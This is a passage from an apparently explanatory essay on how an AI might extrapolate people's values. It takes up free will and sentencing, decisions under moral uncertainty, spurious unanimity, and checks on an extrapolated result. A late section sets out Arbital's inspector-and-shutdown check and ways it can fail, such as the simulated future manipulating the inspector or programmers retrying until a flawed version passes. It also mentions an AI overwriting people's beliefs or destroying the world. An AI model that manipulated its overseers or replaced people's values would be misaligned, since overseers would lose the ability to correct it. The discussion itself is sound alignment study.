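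### Strawson on resentment

The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought both sides of this debate started in the wrong place. His *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts with how people react to one another. If someone treads on his hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but he will resent only the contempt. He calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to other people's good or ill will.

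People drop their resentment for two main kinds of reason. They may learn that someone was pushed or didn't know what would happen, in which case the injury showed no ill will. Or they may learn that the person is a small child or severely deluded. In that second case they take what Strawson calls an objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train the person rather than argue with them. Determinism gives neither reason, because it doesn't imply that everyone acts by accident or that everyone is deluded.

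Strawson adds that people couldn't take an objective attitude to everyone for long, whatever theory they accepted, because ordinary relationships consist largely of reactive attitudes. If they could choose, he thinks they should decide by what human life would gain or lose, regardless of whether determinism is true. He treats punishment as part of the same set of attitudes. Being indignant with Karl involves withdrawing some goodwill and being more willing to accept his suffering, while still seeing him as a member of the moral community. Strawson writes that the framework of these attitudes as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification".

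On this account, Ruth's AI would be wrong to look for a theory of free will beneath her resentment and try to correct it. Strawson thinks philosophers added the metaphysics themselves. His view also raises the worry that an AI that removed her resentment as if it were a symptom would be taking what he calls an objective attitude to her.

Part of Strawson's argument failed, as he later admitted. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, describes an objection that Rajendra Prasad published in 1995. Strawson had listed the things that normally make resentment inappropriate and shown that determinism implies none of them. But determinism might make resentment inappropriate without implying anything on the list. To rule this out, Strawson would have to assume that his list was complete, which is what he needed to prove. Strawson replied that Prasad had shown this "conclusively".

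### Giving up resentment in part

Sceptics can also accept that people will always be capable of resentment and still ask them to give up some of it. De Mesel reports that Paul Russell distinguishes the general tendency to have reactive attitudes from particular instances of them. The tendency may be natural and need no justification, but each instance could still be inappropriate. Similarly, people can't stop being capable of fear, but they can learn that most spiders are harmless.

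Pereboom thinks blame could remain as a moral protest without resentment. Ruth could tell Karl that what he did was wrong and demand that he face it. This kind of blame protects people, helps wrongdoers become better, and can lead to reconciliation. Pereboom and Caruso argue that relationships might even improve, because moral anger is often destructive. This argument uses Strawson's own standard, that the choice should depend on what human life would gain or lose.

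Some sceptics suggest replacing angry blame with disappointment. *Blame It on Disappointment* (Menges, 2020) challenges this suggestion. If Karl's lack of freedom makes anger at him inappropriate, sceptics have to explain why disappointment in him would be more appropriate. They could say that disappointment doesn't involve wanting him to suffer, but the word also covers a reproachful feeling close to anger.

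Strawson left a lot of room for partial change. He thought people could criticize and redirect reactive attitudes from within, and he called these attitudes a "prime realm of self-deception" that can hide guilt and sadism. Many countries have abolished flogging and the death penalty, and people there still resent insults and thank their friends. So Strawson's argument is strong against an AI that would remove all of Ruth's resentment, but it does little to defend the eight years, because she could resent Karl for the rest of her life without wanting him in prison for 20 years rather than 12.

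### Remapping and revising desert

After accepting Prasad's objection, Strawson said he thought acting freely involves being under no overwhelming compulsion, having the means and opportunity to do otherwise, knowing what one is doing, and choosing in the light of one's own beliefs and preferences. None of these conditions requires an uncaused choice. Strawson said he was content if this view made him "a mere compatibilist".

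An AI could use these conditions to remap desert to a freedom that people have, even if, as Arbital suggests, the free will they instinctively believe in can't be defined coherently. Karl meets Strawson's conditions because he was sober, nobody had threatened him, and he could have left through the open door. On a compatibilist remapping, he acted freely and Ruth can still say that he deserves punishment.

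It is less clear that he deserves the same punishment. Pereboom agrees that people control their actions in many ways, and denies only that this is enough for basic desert. He quotes the philosopher Frank Jackson, who argues that determinism is compatible with a freedom "near enough" to the one people ordinarily believe in. Pereboom replies that if accepting this weaker freedom makes someone a compatibilist, nearly everyone in the debate is one, including him. The AI therefore has to find out whether Ruth would think this kind of freedom justifies eight years of suffering. It could tell her about Plum and ask whether she would want him punished as severely as Karl. If she would, compatibilist freedom seems to be enough for her. If not, remapping would preserve her word "deserves" but not her reason for the eight years.

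Manuel Vargas defends revisionism, a position between remapping and scepticism. He thinks the ordinary idea of responsibility includes a freedom that people probably lack, and that they should change the idea but keep most of the practice. As Pereboom describes it, people should go on treating one another as deserving praise and blame because this works better than the alternatives. He objects that blame would then be only an incentive that people call deserved. A revisionist could reply that blame is like a penalty in football, which a referee awards because a player committed a foul, even though the rule exists to improve the game.

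This defence works better for blame in general than for Ruth's last eight years, which have no deterrent or protective effect. A revisionist could support them only if a general practice of giving such sentences did some other good, such as teaching people to take moral reasons seriously. If 12-year sentences did this just as well, the revisionist would drop the eight years too.

### Whether punishment follows belief

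The AI also has to predict how Ruth would react if she stopped believing in the freedom that sceptics deny. *Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) seemed to show that people who believe less in free will punish less. In its first study, 244 Americans completed a questionnaire. Those who believed more strongly in free will were more supportive of punishing people because they deserve it (a standardized coefficient of 0.24), but not of punishing them for the sake of society (−0.02). The first coefficient fell to 0.16 but remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, religion, politics and other differences.

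In the next two studies, students chose a sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. They read that he would first have two years of treatment that was almost certain to reform him, and that further detention would not deter anyone else. Any prison time they added was therefore like Ruth's last eight years.

| What Shariff and colleagues compared | Participants | Average sentence on a 7-point scale | Effect size (d) |
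|---|---|---|---|
| A passage denying free will, against a neutral passage | 46 | 2.91 against 3.96 | 0.82 |
| Articles on brain research, against other science articles | 88 | 3.10 against 3.83 | 0.45 |
| The end of a neuroscience course, against its start | 34 | 2.91 against 3.41 | 0.44 |

The effect size is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. In the first comparison, the average prison sentence was about five years rather than ten. In the second, students who read about brain research also blamed the man less, which statistically accounted for part of their leniency.

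The neuroscience course is weaker evidence than it looks, because students on a geography course also became slightly more lenient, from 3.32 to 3.08, and the difference between the two courses was far from significant (p = 0.64). The neuroscience students who thought they had learned the most about the brain became more lenient, but those with higher grades did not.

Later studies did not support the main result. In *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that challenging people's general belief in free will had no effect on blame or punishment. In a second study they tried six different challenges and still found no effect on blame. But changing people's beliefs about whether a particular person had a choice strongly affected their moral judgments. Whether someone had a choice is the kind of fact Strawson thought people care about.

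In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), including Jonathan Schooler, who had also worked on the 2014 paper, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. They found that experimenters can weaken belief in free will, but by only 0.29 standard deviations. In the nine experiments on punishment, people punished 0.15 standard deviations less, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 less to 0.07 more. Smaller experiments tended to find larger effects, which suggests that researchers were less likely to publish small studies that found nothing. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to zero, although nine experiments are too few for the correction to be reliable. The effect was no larger in the experiments that had demonstrably changed people's beliefs.

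The finding that arguments can slightly weaken belief in free will held up, but not the finding that this makes people punish less. These experiments could easily have missed a small effect, though. Suppose the link in Shariff and colleagues' first study is entirely causal, so that lowering belief by one standard deviation lowers support for retribution by 0.24 standard deviations. A text that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then lower that support by only about 0.07 (0.29 × 0.24), and an experiment would need over 6,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting this. This estimate also makes the effect of 0.82 in 46 students look much too large.

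Reading a page by a famous scientist also made people only slightly less sure of free will, and only for part of an hour, whereas Ruth's AI is trying to work out what she would want if she gave up the belief completely and had time to get used to it. The texts weakened people's belief in dualism by about as much as their belief in free will, so even a clear effect on punishment might have come from a changed view of the soul.

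### What ordinary people mean by free will

Correcting Ruth's belief makes sense only if she holds a view that determinism would undermine. In 2005, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues tested whether people hold such a view by describing a supercomputer that knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, and correctly predicts a bank robbery years before the robber is born. Most participants seemed to be compatibilists, since 76% said that the robber acted of his own free will and 83% said he was to blame.

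In 2007, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe found that people's judgments about moral responsibility can change with how the question is asked. They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens. When they asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. When they described a man in that universe who burns his wife and three children to death so that he can be with his secretary, 72% said he was fully responsible. Nichols and Knobe suggested that strong emotion distorts people's judgment of the particular case. A 2014 meta-analysis by Adam Feltz and Florian Cova found that emotion made only a small difference, which weakens that explanation.

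Cross-cultural studies show a similar contrast. In 2010, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia the abstract question, and most in each place said that responsibility was incompatible with determinism. In 2019, Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues described particular wrongdoers to more than 5,000 people in 20 countries. Participants tended to hold the wrongdoers responsible even if they couldn't have done otherwise. But participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to think that determinism rules out free will.

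Nahmias explains the answers that look incompatibilist differently. He thinks many people take determinism to mean that their thoughts and wishes make no difference to what they do. Determinism doesn't imply this, since a person's reasoning can be one of the causes. If Ruth misunderstood determinism this way, an AI that told her "everything Karl did had causes" could give her a false belief while trying to remove one. To avoid this, the AI would have to explain that Karl attacked her brother because he decided to, and that his decision also had causes.

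An AI could therefore get different answers from Ruth depending on whether it asks about people in general or about Karl. Her answer about Karl is closer to the decision she has to make, but she is also grieving and angry with him. The AI could ask both questions and point out any conflict to her.

### Sentencing Karl

| Treatment | Years that Ruth's AI requests |
|---|---|
| Correct her view to scepticism | 12 |
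| Remap desert to compatibilist freedom | 20 if she thinks this freedom justifies the last eight years, otherwise fewer |
| Keep her view | 20 |
| Leave the question open | 12 for now, with a decision about the other eight before they begin |

The sceptical correction doesn't change the first 12 years, because they never depended on desert. Pereboom might reduce them further. He compares dangerous criminals to people with an infectious disease, whom a government may quarantine even though they aren't to blame for it. This reasoning justifies holding Karl only while he is dangerous, in the least harmful way that works, and with a serious effort to rehabilitate him. Pereboom accepts fines and perhaps short prison terms as deterrents, but thinks long ones use a person merely as a means to other people's safety. If five of the 12 years were only for deterrence, he would object to those five and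 leave seven.

Greene and Cohen's approach, which punishes for the sake of good consequences, could support all 12. The choice between seven and 12 depends on ethics, not on whether Karl had free will. An AI permitted to correct only Ruth's belief about free will should therefore stop at 12. To go down to seven, it would have to replace her moral view that deterrence can justify a long sentence.

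Remapping makes the facts about Karl more important. If the AI discovered that an accomplice had threatened to kill Karl unless he attacked, Karl would no longer meet the conditions for acting freely. Ruth would then probably want a shorter sentence for him, whatever she thought about determinism. An AI should look for facts like these before it raises any philosophical question, because people with very different theories of free will would agree that they matter.

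Keeping Ruth's view of free will is simple, but Karl would spend eight years in prison because of it, whereas Marta mostly risks her own life by keeping her view of identity. Caruso argues that deliberately harming someone requires a high standard of proof, and that the arguments for free will don't meet it. An AI that leaves the question open can use this argument, because it doesn't require scepticism about free will to be true. A defender of retribution could reply that releasing Karl too early would also be unjust to Ruth and her brother. But failing to give someone a deserved punishment seems less serious than imprisoning someone who doesn't deserve it, and courts already accept this when they require strong proof of guilt.

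On nearly every view, Karl has to serve the first 12 years, so the court could wait until near the end of that time to decide about the other eight. By then Ruth may feel differently, or philosophers may have better arguments. The delay would leave both her and Karl uncertain for more than a decade. If the question were still open in year 12, Caruso's standard would favour releasing him.

### When the wish does not depend on the belief

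So far, Ruth has wanted the eight years because she believes Karl had a special kind of freedom. The AI can apply the dependence test by asking whether she would still want them if Karl's past had made the attack inevitable. If she says yes, the sceptical correction to her view of free will would still give 20 years, the same as keeping her view.

Ruth may have given this answer for any of several reasons, and the AI should treat them differently. She may have been a compatibilist all along, despite what she said about Karl's past. In that case her wish never depended on the belief that scepticism would correct, and a sceptic would have to persuade her that compatibilist freedom doesn't justify retribution. Or she may want Karl to suffer because he killed her brother, whether or not he deserves it. This wish for revenge contains no philosophical error for the AI to remove. The AI could report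 it accurately, and the court could still refuse to act on it, as it would if she asked for Karl's children to suffer.

Ruth may also accept the sceptic's argument and find that her anger hasn't changed, much as the Tibetan monastics denied a lasting self and still feared its destruction. The AI would have to ask what she thinks of the anger. If she sees it as left over from a belief she has given up and hopes it will fade, the AI has some reason to request 12 years. If she thinks her anger is part of her loyalty to her brother, it may be a constitutive value. The AI could then look for other ways to honour it, such as time to speak in court or help setting up a memorial, before asking for eight more years.

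Her belief in free will may also depend on her wish to punish. In 2014, Cory Clark and colleagues reported that people believed more strongly in free will after reading about someone's wrongdoing, although later replication attempts had mixed results. If Ruth's belief arose this way and the AI argued her out of it, she might soon find another reason for the eight years. To check, the AI could ask how much freedom she thinks her own son had when he was caught stealing a car.

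## Acting when the right treatment is unclear or people disagree

Ruth's AI can put off deciding about Karl's last eight years in prison, but many decisions can't wait until someone knows whether a view is a mistake or part of what people value. One way to act without knowing is to hedge by choosing an option that turns out fairly well in either case, even if it is best in neither.

Suppose Alfred lives in a town where nearly everyone else thinks that only living tissue can feel, and people treat robot dogs roughly. The town's AI gives a 0.6 chance that this view is a mistake the residents would want it to correct, and a 0.4 chance that it is a constitutive value, a special concern for living things that they would keep whatever they learned. The AI could convert everyone, by correcting the view in its model of every resident and permanently changing the town's charter to protect robot dogs.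 It could instead protect them for a year and let the residents decide whether to continue, or do nothing.

| Option | Worth if the view is a mistake | Worth if the view is a value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert everyone | +100 | −200 | −20 |
| Run a reversible trial | +70 | −10 | 38 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of converting everyone is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, and that of the trial is 0.6 × 70 − 0.4 × 10, or 38. So the AI should run the trial. If p is the chance that the view is a mistake, converting everyone beats the trial only when

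100p − 200(1 − p) > 70p − 10(1 − p)

This requires p to be above 190/220, or about 0.86. The trial beats doing nothing whenever p is above 0.125, so the best choice can be clear even when the AI is very unsure of p.

The AI chooses the trial even though it knows that another option would be better. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) discusses a well-known case like this. Water is about to flood a mine, and 100 miners are in one of two shafts, but nobody knows which. Blocking the right shaft saves them all, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither drowns ten. Blocking neither is the sensible choice even though it is certainly not the best one.

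An AI that acted only on the likelier hypothesis, that the view is a mistake, would convert everyone. Its choice would also depend on how the designer divided up the hypotheses. Suppose the designer splits "the view is a mistake" into a confusion about words, a question with no answer and a plain falsehood, and gives each a probability of 0.2. "The view is a value" is then the most likely hypothesis at 0.4, and the AI does nothing. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) raise the same objection to always following the most likely moral theory.

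The argument for the trial assumes that it can be reversed. After a year of protecting robot dogs, the residents might have lost their special concern for living things, and letting them vote would not bring it back. If the loss from the trial in that case were more than 105, instead of 10, the trial would be worse than doing nothing. The trial would also show only how the residents feel about protecting robot dogs, not whether the dogs feel anything.

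### Whether the treatments share a scale

The main objection to this calculation is that the two columns may not share a scale. If the view is a mistake, the numbers measure how far the AI gives residents what they would want with true beliefs. If it is a value, they measure how far the AI respects what residents already care about. It isn't clear what would make a unit of one equal to a unit of the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues make this objection about moral theories. Gamblers can measure every outcome in dollars, but a theory that only permits or forbids acts has no obvious unit in common with one that only ranks outcomes as better or worse.

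The scale can change the decision. If the numbers in the second column should be less than about a quarter as large, converting everyone has the highest expected value. If they should be more than about ten times as large, doing nothing does. The trial has the highest expected value across the wide range in between, but nobody knows whether the right ratio falls within that range or whether a right ratio exists.

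A designer could give the two hypotheses equal influence by rescaling each column so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The expected values are then 0.80 for the trial, 0.60 for converting everyone and 0.40 for doing nothing. But this makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds the option of scrapping every robot dog, worth −3,000 if the view is a mistake and −5 if it is a value. Doing nothing is better in both cases, but the new option stretches the first scale so much that the other options score almost the same on it, and doing nothing narrowly beats the trial. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes this problem and a way to avoid it. The scale is set without options that are worse than some alternative on every theory.

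### Parliaments and bargains

Other methods don't need a common scale. Bostrom (2009) suggested, as a kind of metaphor, that someone unsure about morality should imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. In the town, 60 delegates would represent the hypothesis that the view is a mistake, and 40 the hypothesis that it is a value.

In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Without a deal, they would expect a 60% chance of converting everyone and a 40% chance of doing nothing. This lottery has an expected value of 60 for the first group and −120 for the second. The trial would give them 70 and −10, so both groups prefer to vote for it. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates' belief in the lottery gives the 60 a reason to compromise with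 the 40 instead of outvoting them.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study a more formal kind of bargaining, based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. For two hypotheses with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it selects the option that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's values on the two hypotheses, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point, the outcome if the two sides make no deal. Multiplying all of one side's values by ten doesn't change which option is chosen, so the method needs no common scale.

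The bargaining method does need a disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no clearly correct way to choose one. If the disagreement point is a lottery between converting everyone and doing nothing, the two sides settle on the trial. If the disagreement point is simply doing nothing, the side that thinks the view is a value refuses even the trial, because it would lose something from any change. The method can also recommend gambling, which is an odd way to make an irreversible decision. If the two sides may agree on a lottery, their best bargain from the first disagreement point is a 79% chance of the trial and a 21% chance of converting everyone permanently.

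The result of bargaining also depends on which decisions are considered together. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny is torn between two moral theories. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Under bargaining, she tosses a coin for each choice if she considers them separately, but if she considers them together, she follows each theory on the choice that is more important according to that theory.

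Bargaining has the advantage that a small chance of something enormous is less likely to dictate the choice than it is under maximizing expected value, though bargaining doesn't avoid the problem completely. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't feel. Because about 10^19 insects are alive, maximizing expected value could still require her to spend nearly all her time and money on them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless tentatively prefer a version of expected value.

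When an AI can divide a resource, Kaczmarek and colleagues allocate each theory a share equal to its probability. If the AI running the power station thought there was a 25% chance that its digital minds can feel, it would set aside 250 of the 1,000 units for them. That would run 2,500 minds and leave the 100 people with more than the 500 units they need. Maximizing expected value gave the minds all 1,000 units. Kaczmarek and colleagues designed their method for uncertainty about morality, and someone could object that whether a digital mind feels anything is a question of fact.

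They also allow trades between the theories. In their example, Jane is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she split her money equally between them, half would pay for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Spending all the money on mosquito nets would be better according to both theories.

A lottery is a more dangerous starting point when the delegates represent real people, because some people may want to hurt others. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, the lottery would give them a 1% chance of getting their way, so they can demand control of the whole future in return for not creating hell.

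### Limits on irreversible acts

A designer could instead forbid irreversible acts that have more than, say, a 5% chance of destroying a value. In the town, this rules out converting everyone, and the AI doesn't have to compare the two hypotheses on one scale. The long reflection applies a similar limit to a whole society.

This rule doesn't determine whether the AI should run the trial or do nothing, or what it should do when every option is irreversible, as on the last day that Marta's clinic could scan her brain. A series of reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change if people adapt to each one and stop wanting to go back. To prevent this, the AI would have to compare each step with the residents' starting point as well as with the previous step.

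### Agreement for opposite reasons

Coherent extrapolated volition relies on agreement among the many people an AI serves. Economists call the general idea the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. But everyone may prefer the same option only because their beliefs conflict, so doing only what they all want may be less safe than it seems.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Each thinks his chance is at least 85%, and they can't both be right. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the men's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, but they don't conclude that it must not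 take place.

Agreement is called spurious unanimity when people support the same option because they differ in both their values and their factual beliefs. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, illustrates it with a poor country that could build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they think it will end their old way of life. The others want it because they think it will add a little convenience without threatening that way of life. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds voting rule because each side thinks it has more than two-thirds of the voters.

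Contested philosophical views can produce the same kind of agreement. Suppose a company wants to start 10,000 digital minds to do office work, which the minds say they want to do. Diana, a dualist, thinks experience occurs only in living brains, so she sees the minds as tools and supports using them to free people from dull jobs. If the minds had interests of their own, she would call the plan slavery. Ivan, an illusionist, thinks satisfied desires are what matter and that digital minds can have desires as real as anyone's. He supports the plan because it would create thousands of satisfied workers. If the minds had no interests, he would oppose it for taking people's jobs without benefiting anyone.

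Suppose Diana and Ivan each value the plan at 1 if they are right about the minds and −5 if they are wrong, and each is 95% sure of being right. The table shows the plan's expected value to each of them under each treatment.

| Treatment | Chance that the minds have interests | Value to Diana | Value to Ivan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both views | 5% for Diana, 95% for Ivan | 0.7 | 0.7 | Both support the plan |
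| Correct both to Diana's view | 5% | 0.7 | −4.7 | Only Diana supports it |
| Correct both to Ivan's view | 95% | −4.7 | 0.7 | Only Ivan supports it |
| Correct both to an even chance | 50% | −2 | −2 | Both oppose it |
| Leave the question open | Anywhere from 5% to 95% | −4.7 to 0.7 | −4.7 to 0.7 | No agreement to act on |

So Diana and Ivan agree only if the AI keeps both views, and in that case one of them must be badly wrong about what the plan will do. An AI that leaves the question open could look for a plan they would both support whatever the answer. For example, the company might use simple software that has no desires, does the dullest tasks and leaves most jobs alone.

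Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that an AI could use here. Under this test, people's agreement on an act counts only if there is some single belief they could all share under which each of them would still support it. Diana supports the plan only if the chance that the minds have interests is below one in six, and Ivan only if it is above five in six. No single probability satisfies both conditions, so the plan fails the test.

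The test treats beliefs and tastes differently because only beliefs can be wrong. If two people trade apples for pears because their tastes differ, neither has made a mistake. In a second version of Mongin's bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group wants only the first result and the other only the second, but both favor the bridge overall. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too, because their reasons conflict. That seems too strict for everyday politics, where people often support the same park or railway for different reasons.

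If Diana's and Ivan's views are beliefs that could be mistaken, an AI should discount their agreement. If the views are constitutive values, their agreement is more like a trade between people with different tastes. So the AI has to decide how to treat their views before it can tell how much their agreement counts.

### Averages and shared beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also show that if society has to respect unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities, then its probabilities must be a weighted average of people's probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of their values. With equal weights, the AI puts the chance that the digital minds have interests at 50% and rejects the plan that Diana and Ivan both support. But averaging gives the AI a probability that neither of them holds, and the theorem doesn't determine whose opinion should have more weight.

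Even when people share a belief, it may not be safe to adopt it. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without telling each other its colour. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both say odd. Someone would say this only after drawing a white ball and assuming the other person's was black. The observer can therefore work out that both balls were white and the number is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) likewise objects that the restricted principle can hold people to an agreement they would drop if they pooled what they know.

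An AI should therefore let people compare their reasons before it counts their votes. This would have prevented the mistake about the urn, but it may not help Diana and Ivan, who could have read all the same arguments about consciousness.

Undecided people can also agree spuriously, even when they all have the same set of beliefs, as *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) points out. Diana and Ivan might both think that any chance from 5% to 95% is reasonable. If each judged the plan by its best case, Diana would use 5% and Ivan 95%, and both would support it again. The paper's remedy applies only to people with the same tastes, and Diana and Ivan have different ones.

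### Checking a finished extrapolation

An AI can test its conclusion about what people would want before acting on it by rerunning the extrapolation with the arguments in a different order, as it could with Marta's advisors. But every run may leave out the same argument or present one side more skilfully than the other.

The AI can also run the extrapolation under different philosophical assumptions, such as functionalism, a biological view of consciousness and illusionism, and see which conclusions hold under all of them. If it did the same with theories of free will, Karl's first 12 years in prison would be justified under every theory, but his last eight would not.

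Agreement between runs for a single person is better evidence than agreement between Diana and Ivan, provided that the person's values stay the same. Marta has reason to get a second medical opinion before the scan whether or not the emulation would be her, so she doesn't need to know which theory is true. But if giving someone a new theory also changes their values, two runs may lead to the same recommendation for opposite reasons, so the AI should compare the reasons as well as the results. Even then, the AI can't detect a mistake that all the theories share. For example, they might all assume that a data centre contains a definite number of minds.

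Another check is whether the original person recognizes the result as theirs. Arbital says that carrying a value over to a better theory should "add up to moral normality", so if Marta sees nothing of herself in the advice, something may have gone wrong. This check is imperfect because people recognize their prejudices as easily as their values. Alfred's neighbour, for example, would be happy with an extrapolation that ignored robot dogs. Some results may also be too complicated for anyone to recognize, as galaxy Joe's ideal world was. Arbital also recommends being ready to back out if the new theory turns out to have serious problems.

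The best-known objection to this check is Arbital's example of the ancient Greeks, who might have rejected a future without glorious deaths in battle. If later values are better, the check would have prevented an improvement, and people today may be just as wrong about something else.

The AI could show the Greeks both its result and how it reached it. Perhaps they thought that dead heroes enjoy their fame, and would care less about glory if they stopped believing this. Seeing that step might change their minds. But if they valued a glorious death for its own sake and had made no mistake about the facts, they could fairly say that the AI had replaced their values. So the objection assumes that their love of glory was an error, and whether it was is the kind of question the extrapolation was supposed to settle.

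Refusing to look at the result is risky too. In another Arbital thought experiment, Greeks refuse on principle because they don't want to be tempted to overrule the result. Their program contains an error they never notice, and the AI turns their world into paperclips.

Arbital's compromise is a single inspector who views the simulated future and may answer only "proceed" or "stop". If the answer is "stop", the programmers learn nothing else, so they can't adjust the details to suit themselves. Arbital suggests putting the inspector in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". The check could fail if something in the simulated future manipulates the inspector's mind. It could also fail if the programmers keep trying until a version passes. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the remaining flaws in the first version to pass would probably all be hidden.

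Views about consciousness make some flaws especially hard to see. Suppose the inspector sees a future in which everyone has uploaded and the emulations say they are happy. This future would look the same whether or not emulations can feel, so the inspector's judgment depends on the theory of consciousness they already held.

Arbital also describes a check for the possibility that most of humanity, even after extrapolation, would want to own artificial people as slaves. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, then separately extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project. The contributors' extrapolated selves can approve or reject the first result but can't edit it. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors' extrapolated selves reject that result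 too, the AI shuts down.

This would help if the contributors cared about artificial people and most others didn't, but not if the AI had wrongly "corrected" everyone to the view that artificial people feel nothing. The contributors' extrapolated selves would then have the same false belief and approve the result, because they would see no slaves in it.
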